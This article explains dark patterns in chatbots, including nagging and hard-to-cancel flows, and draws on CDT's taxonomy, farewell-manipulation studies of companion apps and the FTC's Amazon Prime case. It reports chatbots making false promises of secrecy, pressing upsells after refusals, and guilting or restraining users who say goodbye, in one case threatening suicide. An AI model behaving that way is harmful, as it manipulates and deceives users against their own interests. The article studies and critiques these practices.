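# Dark patterns in conversational AI: finding, documenting and regulating nagging, hard-to-cancel flows and forced action

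## What dark patterns are and where they sit in a chatbot

A dark pattern is a design that steers, pressures or tricks people into acting against their own wishes or interests, to the benefit of the company behind it. Examples include a web shop that adds insurance to the basket without asking and a subscription that takes one click to start but a phone call to cancel.

The user-experience specialist Harry Brignull coined the term "dark pattern" in 2010. In his first post on the idea, *Dark Patterns*, Brignull (2010) argued that these designs take care and a good grasp of psychology, whereas ordinary bad design comes from laziness or mistakes. The website he founded that year, darkpatterns.org, is now deceptive.design (Deceptive Patterns, *Dr Harry Brignull*), and many researchers now use the term "deceptive pattern" instead.

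The idea developed around websites and phone apps, and researchers have recently applied it to conversational interfaces, which people use by talking or typing. Some of these run on fixed scripts and others on a language model. They include general assistants such as ChatGPT and companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI, which companies sell as a friend, partner or confidant.

### Five strategies from the web

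Brignull's original list named types such as "Roach Motel" (easy to get into, hard to get out of) and "Hidden Costs". In *The Dark (Patterns) Side of UX Design* (2018), Gray, Kou and colleagues tried to use the list to sort 118 examples, most of them from social media and designers' blogs. They found that it mixed contexts, strategies and outcomes, so they re-sorted the examples into five strategies, based on what the designer seemed to be trying to achieve.

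| Strategy | How it works | Example from the 2018 collection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nagging | Interrupts the user repeatedly with a request for something the provider wants | Instagram asked users to turn on notifications and offered only "Not Now" and "OK" |
| Obstruction | Makes a task harder than it needs to be, to put people off it | Stamps.com required a phone call during business hours to close an account, and tucked that instruction into its FAQ |
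| Sneaking | Hides, disguises or delays information that matters to the user | SportsDirect.com put an unwanted item in the basket, and shoppers had to leave the checkout to remove it |
| Interface interference | Favours some choices over others through wording or layout | delish.com worded the refusal of its newsletter as "No thanks, I'll have a microwave dinner tonight" |
| Forced action | Requires a particular step before the user can get, or keep, something else | Salesforce.com made people accept a privacy statement before they could unsubscribe from a newsletter |

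The categories overlap. Gray and colleagues also classified the Salesforce page as sneaking, because a hurried reader would miss the statement's permission to pass on personal data.

The labels have also changed since the 2018 scheme. Gray, Santos and colleagues (2024), in *An Ontology of Dark Patterns Knowledge*, merged ten academic and regulatory taxonomies into 64 types on three levels. *Playful but Persuasive* (2025), a study of children's apps, includes a table based on this later work in which nagging and "Forced Continuity", which covers hard-to-cancel subscriptions, are both kinds of forced action. In the 2018 scheme, nagging is its own category and hard-to-cancel subscriptions belong under obstruction. Two studies can therefore report very different amounts of forced action in the same product, and anyone comparing their counts has to check which scheme the coders used.

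*Dark Patterns at Scale* (Mathur, Acar and colleagues, 2019) reported the first large measurement of dark patterns. The researchers built a crawler that opened product pages, put goods in the basket and went on to the checkout, saving the text as it went. Software grouped similar snippets into 10,277 clusters, which the researchers then searched by hand. They found 1,818 instances of dark patterns on 1,254 of about 11,000 shopping sites (about 11.1%).

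That figure is a lower bound, since the method covered only text on product, basket and checkout pages. It found 632 low-stock messages and 393 countdown timers, but only 31 instances of hard-to-cancel services and 6 of forced enrolment (making people open an account or hand over information to finish a task). Nagging is not among the 15 types. The low counts and the absence of nagging probably reflect the method more than the shops, because a crawler that stops at the checkout does not test cancellation and has little chance to record a request that is repeated after a refusal.

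The crawl is old, but such designs are still in use. EPIC (2026), a US privacy group, found in May 2026 that many large platforms, including social networks, data brokers and dating apps, make it needlessly hard to opt out of the collection or sale of personal data. Privacy laws in 21 US states include a right to opt out.

### The replies, the screen and the account

Dark patterns in a chatbot can appear in the model's replies, on the screen around the chat, or in the account and billing system. Where a pattern appears determines who can detect it and who can fix it. A crawler can collect the text of a shopping site because every visitor sees much the same text, whereas a chatbot writes most of its text afresh for each user.

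A dark pattern can appear in a chatbot's replies. For *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots*, Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria (2026) told Meta AI that they wanted to share a secret. Meta AI replied that it would keep the secret and, when pressed, that it "won't tell a soul". Yet Joshi and colleagues point out that employees of chatbot companies may routinely read chat logs for moderation, development and research. The transcript alone doesn't show that the promise is false, because that depends on what the company does with the logs. Only the person in the conversation sees such a promise, and the same prompt may produce a different answer the next day. A screenshot proves that it happened once, but someone has to run the prompt many times to learn how often it happens. Fixing the problem is up to the people who train the model or write its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before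 the user types anything).

The same paper describes an example in the interface, a pop-up that ChatGPT shows after a long session to suggest a break. The option to keep chatting is a large black button. The option to leave is small text with no visible button around it, and its wording, "This was helpful", hardly makes clear that it is the way to leave. Anyone who gets this pop-up can photograph it, and a second person can check the photograph against their own screen, unless the company shows different versions to different users. Interface designers can change the buttons without changing the model.

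The account is the hardest of the three to inspect. According to Google's help pages, which Joshi and colleagues cite, when someone deletes their data from one Google product, the company keeps "some information" about their use of its services until they delete their whole Google Account. Gemini, Google's chatbot, is one of those products. A transcript or screenshot of the chat would not reveal this. Users find out by reading the help pages or trying to delete something, and only Google, or an authority that can demand its records, can establish what data remains. Fixing this would require changing data systems that many products share, so the chatbot team probably could not do it alone.

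### The Center for Democracy & Technology's taxonomy

These three examples come from a longer catalogue that Joshi and colleagues published in May 2026 for the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a Washington nonprofit that works on civil rights and technology policy. They started from the existing literature, hundreds of taxonomies by their account, and collected the dark patterns that other researchers had named in websites, games, social media and robots. They then kept the patterns that could apply to a chatbot, worked out what form each would take there, looked for early examples, and sorted them into five groups.

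| Group | Patterns | One of them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data and memory exploitation | 9 | Default Sharing: storing every chat unless the user deletes it |
| Informationally misleading design | 8 | Impersonation: bots that borrow the identity of real people |
| User autonomy compromised for engagement | 4 | Gamification: Replika's rewards for logging in on consecutive days |
| False social and emotional connection | 7 | Agents Playing on Emotions: suggesting that a user who says goodbye is neglecting the bot |
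| Incentivized and coercive monetization | 9 | Bait and Switch: blurred "romantic selfies" that a Replika user could not open without paying |

The counts above add up to 37 patterns. The report's appendix has only 33 rows because four of them combine two patterns each.

CDT grouped the patterns by the kind of risk they pose, so the older strategies are spread across its categories. Persistent upgrade banners, a form of nagging, appear under monetization as Pressured Selling. Difficult to Delete, a form of obstruction, appears under data exploitation. So does Coercion, the closest match to forced action, which makes people hand over data or complete a task to gain access. None of the 37 patterns is about making a paid subscription hard to cancel, one of the best-known dark patterns on the web, so anyone using the taxonomy as a checklist will need to add it.

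The list shows which patterns are possible in a chatbot, and Joshi and colleagues acknowledge its limits. They describe the effects on users as hypothetical. They separate publicly documented cases from their own exploratory prompts, and ask readers to treat the examples as indicative because a model's answers vary between sessions and over time. Some entries have no chatbot example. The researchers had not yet observed Payment to Avoid Negative Consequences (charging people to keep something they already have, such as a chatbot's memory of them), and had no evidence that companies aim advertising or other pressure at users in moments of distress.

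A few of the examples are also debatable. When asked about furniture, ChatGPT and Claude requested the dimensions of the room, which CDT labels Privacy Zuckering, Brignull's name for tricking people into sharing more than they meant to. But room dimensions are useful for choosing furniture, and CDT concedes that such questions can be helpful. It worries about persistent requests from a company that profits from the data. It also says that a few patterns on its list, such as Agents Playing on Emotions, are dark on their own, while many others become harmful mainly in combination, as when a companion app first builds an attachment and then uses it to sell upgrades.

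### Whether a dark pattern needs an intention

Brignull distinguished dark patterns from careless designs, which he called antipatterns, by the designer's intent. *DECEPTICON* (2025), a paper on how dark patterns affect AI agents that browse the web, still treats intent to deceive or manipulate as central to the definition. A usability smell, a concept closely related to the antipattern, is a sign of poor interaction design that frustrates users without benefiting the provider.

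Intent was already an awkward test for websites. Dickinson (2026), in *Dark Patterns and Consumer Protection Law for App Makers*, describes how a company can produce a dark pattern by accident through A/B testing, in which it shows two versions of a page to different users and keeps the one that scores better. Suppose a team swaps the "yes" and "no" buttons on a mailing-list form with no intent to deceive. Sign-ups rise because people press the wrong button out of habit, and the team adopts the new version without asking why sign-ups rose.

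The link between designer and result is even looser with a language model, because nobody writes the individual replies. They depend on training data, fine-tuning, the system prompt and the user's own words, and a company that trains its model to be agreeable may get flattery it didn't intend. Joshi and colleagues accept that a chatbot's dark patterns may arise without a designer's deliberate choice, but they don't think this excuses the provider. Some platforms show a given pattern and others do not, which suggests that design decisions matter, and developers can adjust a model's tone and how strongly it encourages people to keep talking. They therefore judge from the user's side and count a pattern whether or not anyone intended it. *A Scenario Analysis of Ethical Issues in Dark Patterns and Their Research* (2025) similarly defines dark patterns by what a design makes people do. Its definition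 also covers software beyond the user interface, which leaves room for a model's replies.

Even if the definition of a dark pattern doesn't require intent, who gains from it can still distinguish one from an ordinary usability problem. A chat window that loses a half-typed message annoys the user and earns the company nothing. A cancellation page that fails to load may also be an accident, but the company goes on collecting the fee, so the fault deserves investigation as a possible dark pattern. The case is stronger if the company learns of the fault and doesn't fix it. Gray and colleagues asked in 2018 whether designers become culpable once they know that a design does harm.

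A design is not a dark pattern just because the provider gains from it. Dickinson discusses a 2020 study by Di Geronimo and colleagues, who found dark patterns in 95% of 240 popular mobile apps. They counted any design that seemed to benefit the system instead of the user. Dickinson objects that free apps depend on advertising and data, so this test includes many designs that are part of an ordinary bargain. The objection seems right, and it is a reason for the definition to require both that the design works against what the user wants and that the provider benefits.

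The legal definition is narrower because consumer law, as Joshi and colleagues note, concentrates on unfair or deceptive commercial practices that lead someone to part with money, data or another thing of value, whereas design researchers also count psychological and cumulative harms. In the United States, Dickinson explains, a design is unlawfully deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer, whether or not the designer intended it. Annoyance or inconvenience is not enough. He regards the Instagram prompt as a borderline case, because a user who keeps seeing it, with no way to answer "never", might conclude that notifications are compulsory.

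Whether Meta AI's promise of secrecy is a dark pattern depends on which of these definitions is used. CDT counts it as one as it stands. Under the deception standard that Dickinson describes, it would count if a reasonable consumer would believe the promise and be misled by it. Applying the intent-based definition would require the company's internal records on how it trained and instructed the model, because the conversation alone could not establish intent.

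## Telling nagging from ordinary helpfulness

Nagging is fairly easy to spot on a phone screen, as with Instagram's recurring notification prompt. It is harder to spot in a conversation, because people expect a good assistant to offer things unasked. The same question, such as "Shall I turn this into a shopping list?", may be a useful offer or a way to keep someone on the app.

In August 2022, before ChatGPT's release, Alberts, Lyngs and Van Kleek (2024), in *Computers as Bad Social Actors*, asked 80 smartphone users about times when an automated system had spoken to them in a way they disliked. Eleven of them then kept a diary of irritating notifications for about a week and gave interviews. In the survey, 26% described behaviour that the researchers coded as "pushy", such as giving orders, writing in capitals or repeating a prompt, and 21% described messages that played on their emotions.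 The researchers asked for bad experiences, so these percentages don't show how common such messages are.

From this material, Alberts and colleagues defined "social dark patterns", which steer people's behaviour by using social cues to make them treat software as someone whose feelings and opinions matter. Earlier papers had raised the idea for social robots but had not asked users about it. One of Alberts and colleagues' themes, "agents playing on emotions", has the same name as an entry in CDT's taxonomy.

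A pushy tone is not enough to identify a dark pattern, because some pushy messages are meant to help. One study participant disliked Duolingo's reminders to practise French, and another felt that a self-checkout machine was shouting at her.

### A test with four questions

1. Who gains from the request? Look for money, data or time spent in the app. If only the user gains, the request may be irritating, but it isn't nagging in the sense used here.
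2. Has the user already refused? Saying no, closing a banner and saving an instruction all count. Silence is weaker evidence, since people skip over plenty of things they don't mind.
3. How often does the request return? Count every request for the same thing after the first refusal, including reworded ones, and note how many replies the count covers.
4. Can the user switch it off? Find the setting or give the instruction, then check that the requests stop.

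Nagging is a request that benefits the provider and is repeated after the user refuses. There is no agreed number of repeats that counts as nagging. A single repeat could be an error in which the model failed to take account of the earlier refusal, but two or more in a short chat are hard to excuse that way. A switch that turns the requests off is a partial defence if it works and users can find it. If the requests continue after a user turns them off, the case for calling them nagging is stronger, because using the switch was another refusal.

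Coders also need a rule for how long a refusal lasts. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026), a study of chatbots' replies to people with suicidal thoughts, has a good rule that once the user has refused to contact anyone else, the refusal stands for the rest of the conversation, even if the topic changes. A chatbot that suggests outside help again is repeating a request after a refusal, but it is sending the user to someone else, and the provider gains little except perhaps some legal protection. The first question of the test therefore excludes this behavior from nagging, and whether the chatbot should keep suggesting help is a clinical question.

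### Counting requests in a transcript

In an invented example, a woman using a companion app wants to rehearse a difficult phone call to her landlord. The chatbot's first reply suggests practising aloud on a voice call, a feature for paying subscribers. She answers that typing is fine. The count starts with this first refusal.

The second reply helps with her wording and asks for nothing. The third adds that practising aloud works better and that Premium includes voice calls, which is the first request to buy Premium. She ignores it and asks what to do if the landlord gets angry. The fourth reply answers her and offers to turn her points into a checklist, and she accepts. The fifth contains the checklist, and she says she is off to bed. The sixth wishes her good night and mentions that Premium is half price until midnight. This is the second request, since the purchase is the same even at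 a discount. She writes that she has already said no. The seventh reply apologises, then adds that the offer is there if she changes her mind.

Coders could disagree about that last line. It makes no outright request, but it keeps the sale open after a second explicit refusal. The sensible record is "two clear requests and one borderline, in six replies after the first refusal", with the exact wording so that others can make their own count. The checklist doesn't count because she wanted it and had not refused it. A coder who counted every offer would have reached five and mixed the checklist up with the sales pitch.

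The provider stands to gain a subscription, so this is nagging on either count. The transcript doesn't contain the answer to the fourth question, so someone has to look for a setting that turns off promotions, use it, and hold a similar conversation.

### Upgrade prompts, follow-up offers and spoken suggestions

The same questions give different answers for different kinds of request.

| Case | What the provider gains | What counts as a refusal | What to check about switching it off |
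| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Upgrade prompt | A sale | Closing the prompt or saying no | Whether anything short of paying stops it |
| Follow-up offer after each reply | Sometimes longer use | An instruction to stop | Whether the instruction still works in a new chat |
| Voice assistant's unasked suggestion | Depends on what it suggests | Saying no | Whether there is a setting for suggestions, and whether it covers all of them |
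| Plea not to leave | A longer session | The goodbye itself | Whether a request for plain goodbyes works |

An upgrade prompt obviously benefits the provider, so whether it counts as nagging depends on repetition. Users need to be told that the day's free messages have run out, at least the first time. The case is harder when the conversation itself uses up the allowance. *Defining Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns*, a paper by Hiniker, Chen and colleagues for an April 2026 workshop, describes companion-app users who hit a paywall partway through arguments the chatbot had started. One said that arguing used up the free messages quickly. Under the nagging test, only the repeated paywall notices would count. The argument is a separate problem, and these accounts don't establish that anyone set the chatbot up to quarrel for money.

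Follow-up offers are the most disputed of the four cases. Hiniker and colleagues, whose material includes the complete ChatGPT histories of 85 teenagers and young adults, often saw the same loop in ChatGPT and Claude. The reply praises the question, answers it, and then offers something more, such as further ways to cook potatoes. They argue that longer conversations benefit companies that sell advertising or charge users for going past a message limit. It is less clear that a company gains when a subscriber never reaches the limit, because it pays for the computing power that each extra reply uses.

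Many users dislike these offers. On Google's developer forum, Hernando reported in *Model keeps asking “Is there anything else I can help you with?”* that the question followed almost every reply, including in voice mode. Two posts on OpenAI's forum are more relevant to the test because the users had already refused such offers. In *Serious Report*, a user who prepares lessons with ChatGPT wrote that it kept suggesting next steps after being told to do so only when asked. In *New tendency of ending all messages with “Just say”*, another user reported that a saved standing instruction against such endings made no difference. If these accounts are accurate, both cases meet the second and third questions and fail the fourth. It is unclear whether OpenAI gained anything. If it didn't, the fault is a usability smell.

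Suggestions can have an off switch that works. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) describe a feature, launched in October for its coding tool Codex, that suggests the user's next message. It is on by default, but the suggestion stays in the message box until the user accepts it, and a named setting turns it off. Offers that the model writes into its replies have no such setting. The user can only ask the model to stop, and it may not comply.

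Benchmarks that count follow-up offers don't necessarily measure nagging. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 language models against a code of conduct that bars "engagement hooks", meaning any tactic that prolongs a conversation, encourages return visits or fosters dependency beyond what the user asked for. The ban is a default that an informed adult may override. A hook counts the first time it appears, even if the user hasn't refused anything. The best model, Grok-4.7, broke 13.8% of the benchmark's checks, but those checks also cover flattery, claims to have feelings and other behaviour, so the figure isn't a rate of hooks or of nagging. DarkBench, an earlier benchmark, has a similar category for user retention.

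Spoken suggestions are harder to ignore than written ones because the listener has to wait for them to finish. People still seem to want some. In *Eliciting and Analysing Users' Envisioned Dialogues with Perfect Voice Assistants* (2021), participants wrote conversations with their ideal assistant, and 51.7% included at least one recommendation from it. Some had the assistant correct them, for instance by advising them to turn the music down because the neighbours had complained before.

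The content of the suggestion therefore matters a great deal. Advice about the neighbours serves the user, while an offer of the manufacturer's own music subscription after a question about the weather serves the manufacturer. The offer becomes nagging if the assistant keeps repeating it after the user says no. There is little evidence on how often this happens. Mildner, Bartl and colleagues (2024) noted in *Listening to the Voices* that research on dark patterns had paid little attention to voice and chat interfaces.

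### Pleas not to leave

The most detailed evidence on goodbyes comes from *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025), a Harvard Business School working paper. The paper first examined whether people say goodbye to chatbots. It found a farewell in 23.2% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, in 11.5% of 20,810 with the wellness companion Flourish, and in 11.8% of 2,198 from an earlier study of loneliness. The share rose above half in long conversations.

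They then held 200 conversations on each of six apps: PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.AI, Chai and Flourish. The users were simulated, although they call these "1,200 real farewells" in the paper's abstract. GPT-4o wrote the user's side for four exchanges, then the researchers sent a goodbye picked at random from a fixed list. Two of the researchers classified the app's next reply.

Under the study's definition, emotional manipulation appeared in 59% of the replies from PolyBuzz, 57% from Talkie, 31% from Replika, 26.5% from Character.AI and 13.5% from Chai. Flourish, which a public benefit corporation runs, had none. The headline rate of 37% is the average for the first five apps, and including Flourish would lower it to 31%.

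The researchers sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics and tested five of them in experiments. The table gives each tactic's share of these replies. The shares add up to 107%, so some replies must have received two labels. The next two columns show what people did after saying goodbye in the first experiment. The last column shows how strongly a different group, in the third experiment, said they would want to stop using such an app.

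| Tactic | Share in the audit | Reply in the experiments | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds stayed | Intent to quit (0–100) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Premature exit | 34% | "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect | 21% | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |
| Pressure to respond | 20% | "I didn't even get an answer!" | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Fear of missing out | 16% | "I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
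| Physical or coercive restraint | 13% | "No, you're not going" | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | 3% | Not tested | – | – | – |
| Neutral reply, for comparison | – | "Goodbye and take care" (third experiment: "Okay. That's all for now") | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |

The abstract mentions four preregistered experiments, but the paper describes three, with 3,458 participants after exclusions. In the first, 1,161 adults chatted for 15 minutes with a companion built on GPT-4, said goodbye when prompted, and received either a neutral reply or one that used one of five tactics. They could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. All five tactics kept people longer than the neutral reply did. The fear-of-missing-out reply had the largest effect and is the source of the paper's claim of "up to 14×" more engagement. That figure is the increase over the neutral reply, and the total of 3.60 messages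 is nearly 16 times the neutral reply's 0.23.

The extra time was about 80 seconds, which is less dramatic than the multiple sounds. Some of the effect is also ordinary conversation, since "one more thing" invites a reply in a way that "take care" doesn't. The participants were paid and said goodbye on instruction, so the experiment can't show how the lines affect someone who needs to go to bed.

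The study gives good evidence that people did not stay longer simply because they enjoyed it. Curiosity explained part of the effect of the fear-of-missing-out line, and anger explained part of the increase in messages under every tactic. Enjoyment explained none of these effects. The study also examined 250 conversations in which people wrote at least once more after a manipulative reply. In 75% of them, people repeated that they were leaving, and 43% included a polite response, which sometimes reassured the chatbot.

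In the second experiment, 1,160 people got either the fear-of-missing-out line or a neutral goodbye after 5 or 15 minutes of chat. The line worked again, and the length of the earlier chat made no difference.

The third experiment tested whether these tactics could harm the provider. Its 1,137 participants read and rated a short exchange from a fictional app. The restraint and neglect lines made people more inclined to quit, to warn others and to hold the company legally liable. The fear-of-missing-out line raised none of these significantly, although people rated it as more manipulative than the neutral reply. Because the app was fictional, the experiment could not measure actual cancellations. Still, fear of missing out, the tactic that held people longest, seems to harm the provider least, and few people may complain about it.

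The most common tactic in the audit, premature exit, is also the mildest, and a friend might well say "leaving already?" Without it, at least 246 of the 1,000 replies from the five apps, about a quarter, would still count as using a tactic. The researchers picked popular characters at random on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, so the percentages for those apps depend partly on which characters they drew. The paper does not give app versions or a date for the audit, but the audit must predate the first experiment, which reused its messages on 24 May 2025.

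Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the audit on later versions, so the rates are best read as a record of early 2025. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026) examined the interfaces of five companion apps, and *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) ran simulated users through Replika Pro, but neither tested farewells.

The audit by De Freitas and colleagues answers the first two questions of the nagging test. A longer session helps an app that sells advertising or subscriptions, and a goodbye is a clear enough refusal to continue. But the audit recorded only one reply after each goodbye, so it can't show whether the pleas would have continued. It documents emotional pressure on people who are leaving, which can be a dark pattern in its own right. To establish nagging, a tester would have to repeat the goodbye and count the pleas that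 follow.

### Companions that won't let go

Repetition is easier to see in long relationships. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (September 2026), Chen and Hiniker interviewed 16 people from seven countries who had begun a romantic relationship with an AI companion between the ages of 18 and 25. Ten of the relationships were ongoing. They recruited participants through Reddit, RedNote and Discord and by writing to people who had posted about their experiences. Each interview lasted about an hour, and 13 participants also shared screenshots from their chat histories. The products included Replika, Character.AI and Kindroid, as well as general assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek.

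Chen and Hiniker sorted the companions' behaviour into three groups: manufacturing intimacy, fostering co-dependency and violating the user's boundaries. The second group includes what they call "endless coaxing", in which replies kept ending with another question. One man told his companion that he felt a bit down, and he felt better after they talked it over. In its next message, the companion asked him to say more about how he felt now.

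Several of the accounts are useful for trying out the nagging test. One woman told her companion to stop making sexual remarks, and it apologised but then started again. Her refusal and the companion's return to the behaviour are both clear, but the provider's gain has to be inferred. Another woman said her companion repeatedly asked every morning whether she really loved him. She kept saying yes, so there was no refusal and the test misses this behaviour, even though it clearly wore her down. A third received phone notifications asking why she was with another person, which she could at least turn off in the phone's settings.

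In the most extreme case, a companion threatened suicide when a user tried to end the relationship. Another user had created the character, based on someone in a book who had a mental illness. Chen and Hiniker write that companions "are designed to hold onto" their users, but interviews and screenshots can't show whether anyone designed them to do so. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether such messages come from a developer's instructions or emerge from training. The threat can still count as a dark pattern under a definition that doesn't require intent, but anyone who wants it fixed needs to know whether to approach the model's developer, the app company or the character's author.

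The study's main concept is the "relationship-based deceptive pattern", an interface pattern that exploits people's impulse to form and maintain relationships so that they act in the product's interest instead of their own. Hiniker and colleagues had introduced it at the April workshop with seven examples: baiting users into arguments, isolating them from other people, manufacturing intimacy, endless coaxing, soliciting care, excessive validation and gaslighting. Only some of these are nagging. Coaxing and soliciting care involve requests that can recur, but excessive validation may involve no request.

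A study of sixteen volunteers can show that these things happen but not how often. Chen and Hiniker acknowledge this, and add that a few participants were unusually heavy users and that all sixteen chose which parts of their chats to share.

### Welcome and unwelcome offers

One objection is that people like much of this. *Continuation prompt strategy*, another post on OpenAI's forum, suggests that follow-up offers exist to save typing and anticipate the next step. Even the user who complained about "just say" endings acknowledged that others might not mind them. Warmth can be welcome too. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants felt cared for when her companion brought up small details she had mentioned days before. In *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation*, curiosity was the main emotion in 39.8% of Replika's replies. The paper interprets this as a way to sustain engagement, but a good listener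 would sound similarly curious.

This reply is right about offers and warmth in general. A warm goodbye doesn't have to keep people in a conversation. In the first farewell experiment, the neutral goodbye wished people a calm and peaceful day, and most of them then left.

Providers' logs already contain much of the evidence that could separate welcome offers from nagging. The most useful figure would be how often people accept an offer, counted separately for those who have already refused one. If acceptance is reasonably high at first and close to zero after a refusal, the first offer is a service and the later ones are nagging. A randomised trial of a visible off switch would also show how many people turn the offers off and whether they get less done without them. Outside researchers can ask people, ideally the next day, whether they were glad they stayed.

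However, accepting an offer doesn't always mean that a person wanted what was offered. In the conversations that the researchers read, everyone who got the "one more thing" line showed curiosity about what the chatbot would say, but they agreed to hear it without knowing what it was. People who accept an offer of a shopping list know what they will get, so their "yes" is much better evidence that they wanted it.

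## Tracing a hard-to-cancel flow

A hard-to-cancel flow hides, lengthens or blocks the steps for ending a subscription, account or contract, which can leave people paying for something they want to cancel. Most of the good evidence comes from websites. Like CDT's taxonomy, the benchmark *DarkBench* (2025) omits hard-to-cancel subscriptions. Its stated reason is that cancellation isn't a core part of the conversation. That is reasonable when the cancel button is in an account menu, but not when a company makes its customers ask a chatbot to cancel.

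### Mapping the exit

An exit map records everything that happens between a user's decision to leave and proof that they have left.

1. Sign up as an ordinary customer and record that too, including the device and who takes the payment.
2. Decide what leaving means. Stopping the payments, deleting the account and erasing the stored chats can be separate jobs, and each needs its own map.
3. Start from the home screen or an open chat. A tester who starts from a direct link to the cancellation page skips the search for it, which may be the hardest part.
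4. Log every screen, message and wait, and every change of channel, such as a move from chat to email. Note where the other buttons on each screen lead.
5. Refuse each offer once, in plain words, and carry on. Count repeated offers separately.
6. Continue until a confirmation arrives with an end date, then check the next bill.

In an invented example, a tester subscribes to a chatbot called Pallo for $15 a month. Signing up on its website takes two minutes and three steps: choosing a plan, entering card details and confirming. A month later she tries to cancel.

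| Step | What happens (invented) | Minutes | What the step adds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | She opens the billing settings and finds "Change plan" but no way to cancel | 1 | Search |
| 2 | She finds a help page that tells customers to ask the chatbot | 2 | Search |
| 3 | She asks the chatbot to cancel, and it asks why | 1 | Change of channel, question |
| 4 | She gives a reason, and it offers three months at half price | 1 | First offer |
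| 5 | She declines, and it offers a month's pause | 1 | Second offer |
| 6 | She declines, and it promises a cancellation link by email | 1 | Change of channel |
| 7 | She waits for the email | 14 | Wait |
| 8 | She follows the link to the website and signs in with a code | 2 | Change of channel, identity check |
| 9 | The page repeats the half-price offer, and she declines | 1 | Third offer |
| 10 | She presses "Cancel now" and gets a confirmation with an end date | 1 | Finish |

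Leaving took ten steps and 25 minutes and involved three offers and three changes of channel, whereas joining took three steps and two minutes, with no offers or changes of channel. The tester spent 14 of the 25 minutes waiting for the email. That wait might be shorter on another day, so she should also report the 11 minutes she spent actively cancelling.

Sign-up is a useful benchmark for cancellation, but a fair exit can be somewhat longer. *Redesigning Trust* (2026), a paper on financial interfaces, describes lopsided cancellation friction as manipulation of someone who has already decided to leave, but accepts that leaving need not be as easy as joining. A second benchmark is the shortest exit that would still protect the customer and let the company make its case once. For Pallo, that would be four steps taking about five minutes: the settings page, the sign-in code, one offer and the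 confirmation. The company would have to explain the other six steps and 20 minutes.

### The Amazon Prime case

The most detailed public account of a cancellation process comes from a lawsuit that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer-protection agency, filed against Amazon in June 2023. The FTC alleged that Amazon enrolled people in Prime, its subscription for fast delivery, video and music, without their consent and deliberately made cancelling difficult. Amazon called the cancellation process "Iliad", after Homer's epic about the Trojan War.

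The FTC's *Amended Complaint* (2023) documents the cancellation process click by click, with pictures of the pages. A member first had to find the "Prime Membership" link, the eleventh item in the third column of a menu. On the next page, a "Manage Membership" button opened a short list with "End Membership" at the bottom. Pressing that opened the first of three further pages instead of ending the membership.

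The first of these summarised the benefits the member had used and linked to shopping deals, videos and music. The next offered other prices, such as annual payment or a student discount. On both, the member had to press "Continue to Cancel" to go on. The buttons beside it, which set a reminder or kept Prime, ended the process without cancelling the membership. The last page had five buttons, and the one that cancelled immediately, "End Now", was at the bottom. By then the member had seen "Remind Me Later" four times.

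The FTC counted four pages, six clicks and fifteen options to cancel, against one or two clicks to join. On a phone, cancelling took at least eight pages and eight taps. People could join through Amazon's Fire TV but could not cancel there. The comparison seems fair. Joining was quick because shoppers at the checkout were already giving Amazon their payment details, and cancelling needed no new details either. The FTC is less convincing when it stresses that only one of the five final buttons cancelled immediately. Another, "End on [date]", gave no refund but stopped the membership from renewing, which is all that many people want.

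Customer service staff could cancel a membership themselves, but according to the FTC, company policy required them to send callers who wanted to cancel to the online process. An exit map that covered only the website would have missed this policy.

If a company claims that people who start to cancel and then stop have changed their minds, a good check is whether they keep using the service. People who took a better offer should keep using it, but people who gave up may not. The FTC's complaint says Amazon judged its cancellation process by how many cancellations it prevented. The complaint also gives figures for how many people entered the process in 2020 without cancelling and how many of those used no Prime services in the next 30 days, but the public version redacts both numbers. A chatbot company could run the same check on its own logs.

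Amazon settled in September 2025, the week the trial opened. The FTC announced a $1 billion civil penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds for an estimated 35 million people affected by unwanted enrolment or delayed cancellation. It also said internal documents showed executives and employees knowingly discussing the problems. Amazon did not admit guilt. Axios' *Amazon reaches $2.5 billion settlement over FTC's Prime lawsuit* (2025) quotes the company as saying it works "incredibly hard" to make joining and cancelling clear and simple.

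The *Stipulated Final Order* (2025) from the US District Court for the Western District of Washington binds Amazon for ten years. Cancelling Prime must not be "difficult, costly, confusing, or time consuming", and members must be able to cancel through the medium they used to join. Amazon must also give shoppers a clear button for declining Prime, and the sign-up page must state the price and that Prime renews automatically. If the FTC adopts a new subscription rule (a "click-to-cancel" rule), that rule will replace these requirements.

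People could claim refunds if they had started to cancel online between June 2019 and June 2025 but failed to finish, or if they had mistakenly accepted an offer to stay. The refund covered fees paid since the first failed attempt, up to $51, and was limited to people who had used no more than ten Prime benefits in a 12-month period. Both the order and the check on abandoned cancellations therefore treat low use as a sign that someone did not want the membership.

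The order also requires Amazon to keep a digital copy of every distinct page in its sign-up and cancellation processes, for every kind of device, including whatever appears when a user follows a link or hovers over something. This is a good standard for outside testers too.

The settlement leaves open how many pages or offers make a cancellation process unlawful. A week earlier, the judge had ruled that Amazon broke the law by taking billing details before disclosing all the important terms of Prime. That ruling concerns signing up, and the order lists no finding about cancellation.

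### When the chatbot is the product

Canceling a chatbot subscription can be confusing even if nobody meant to make it difficult. People who subscribe inside a phone app often pay Apple or Google, so the chatbot company's website may have no cancel button for them. Deleting the app does not stop the payments. Amazon Prime cancellations also depended on where the customer had signed up. On a help page that the FTC reproduces, Amazon told people who had joined through its Android shopping app to manage their membership through Google, and referred those who got Prime through another company, such as the phone company Sprint, to that company.

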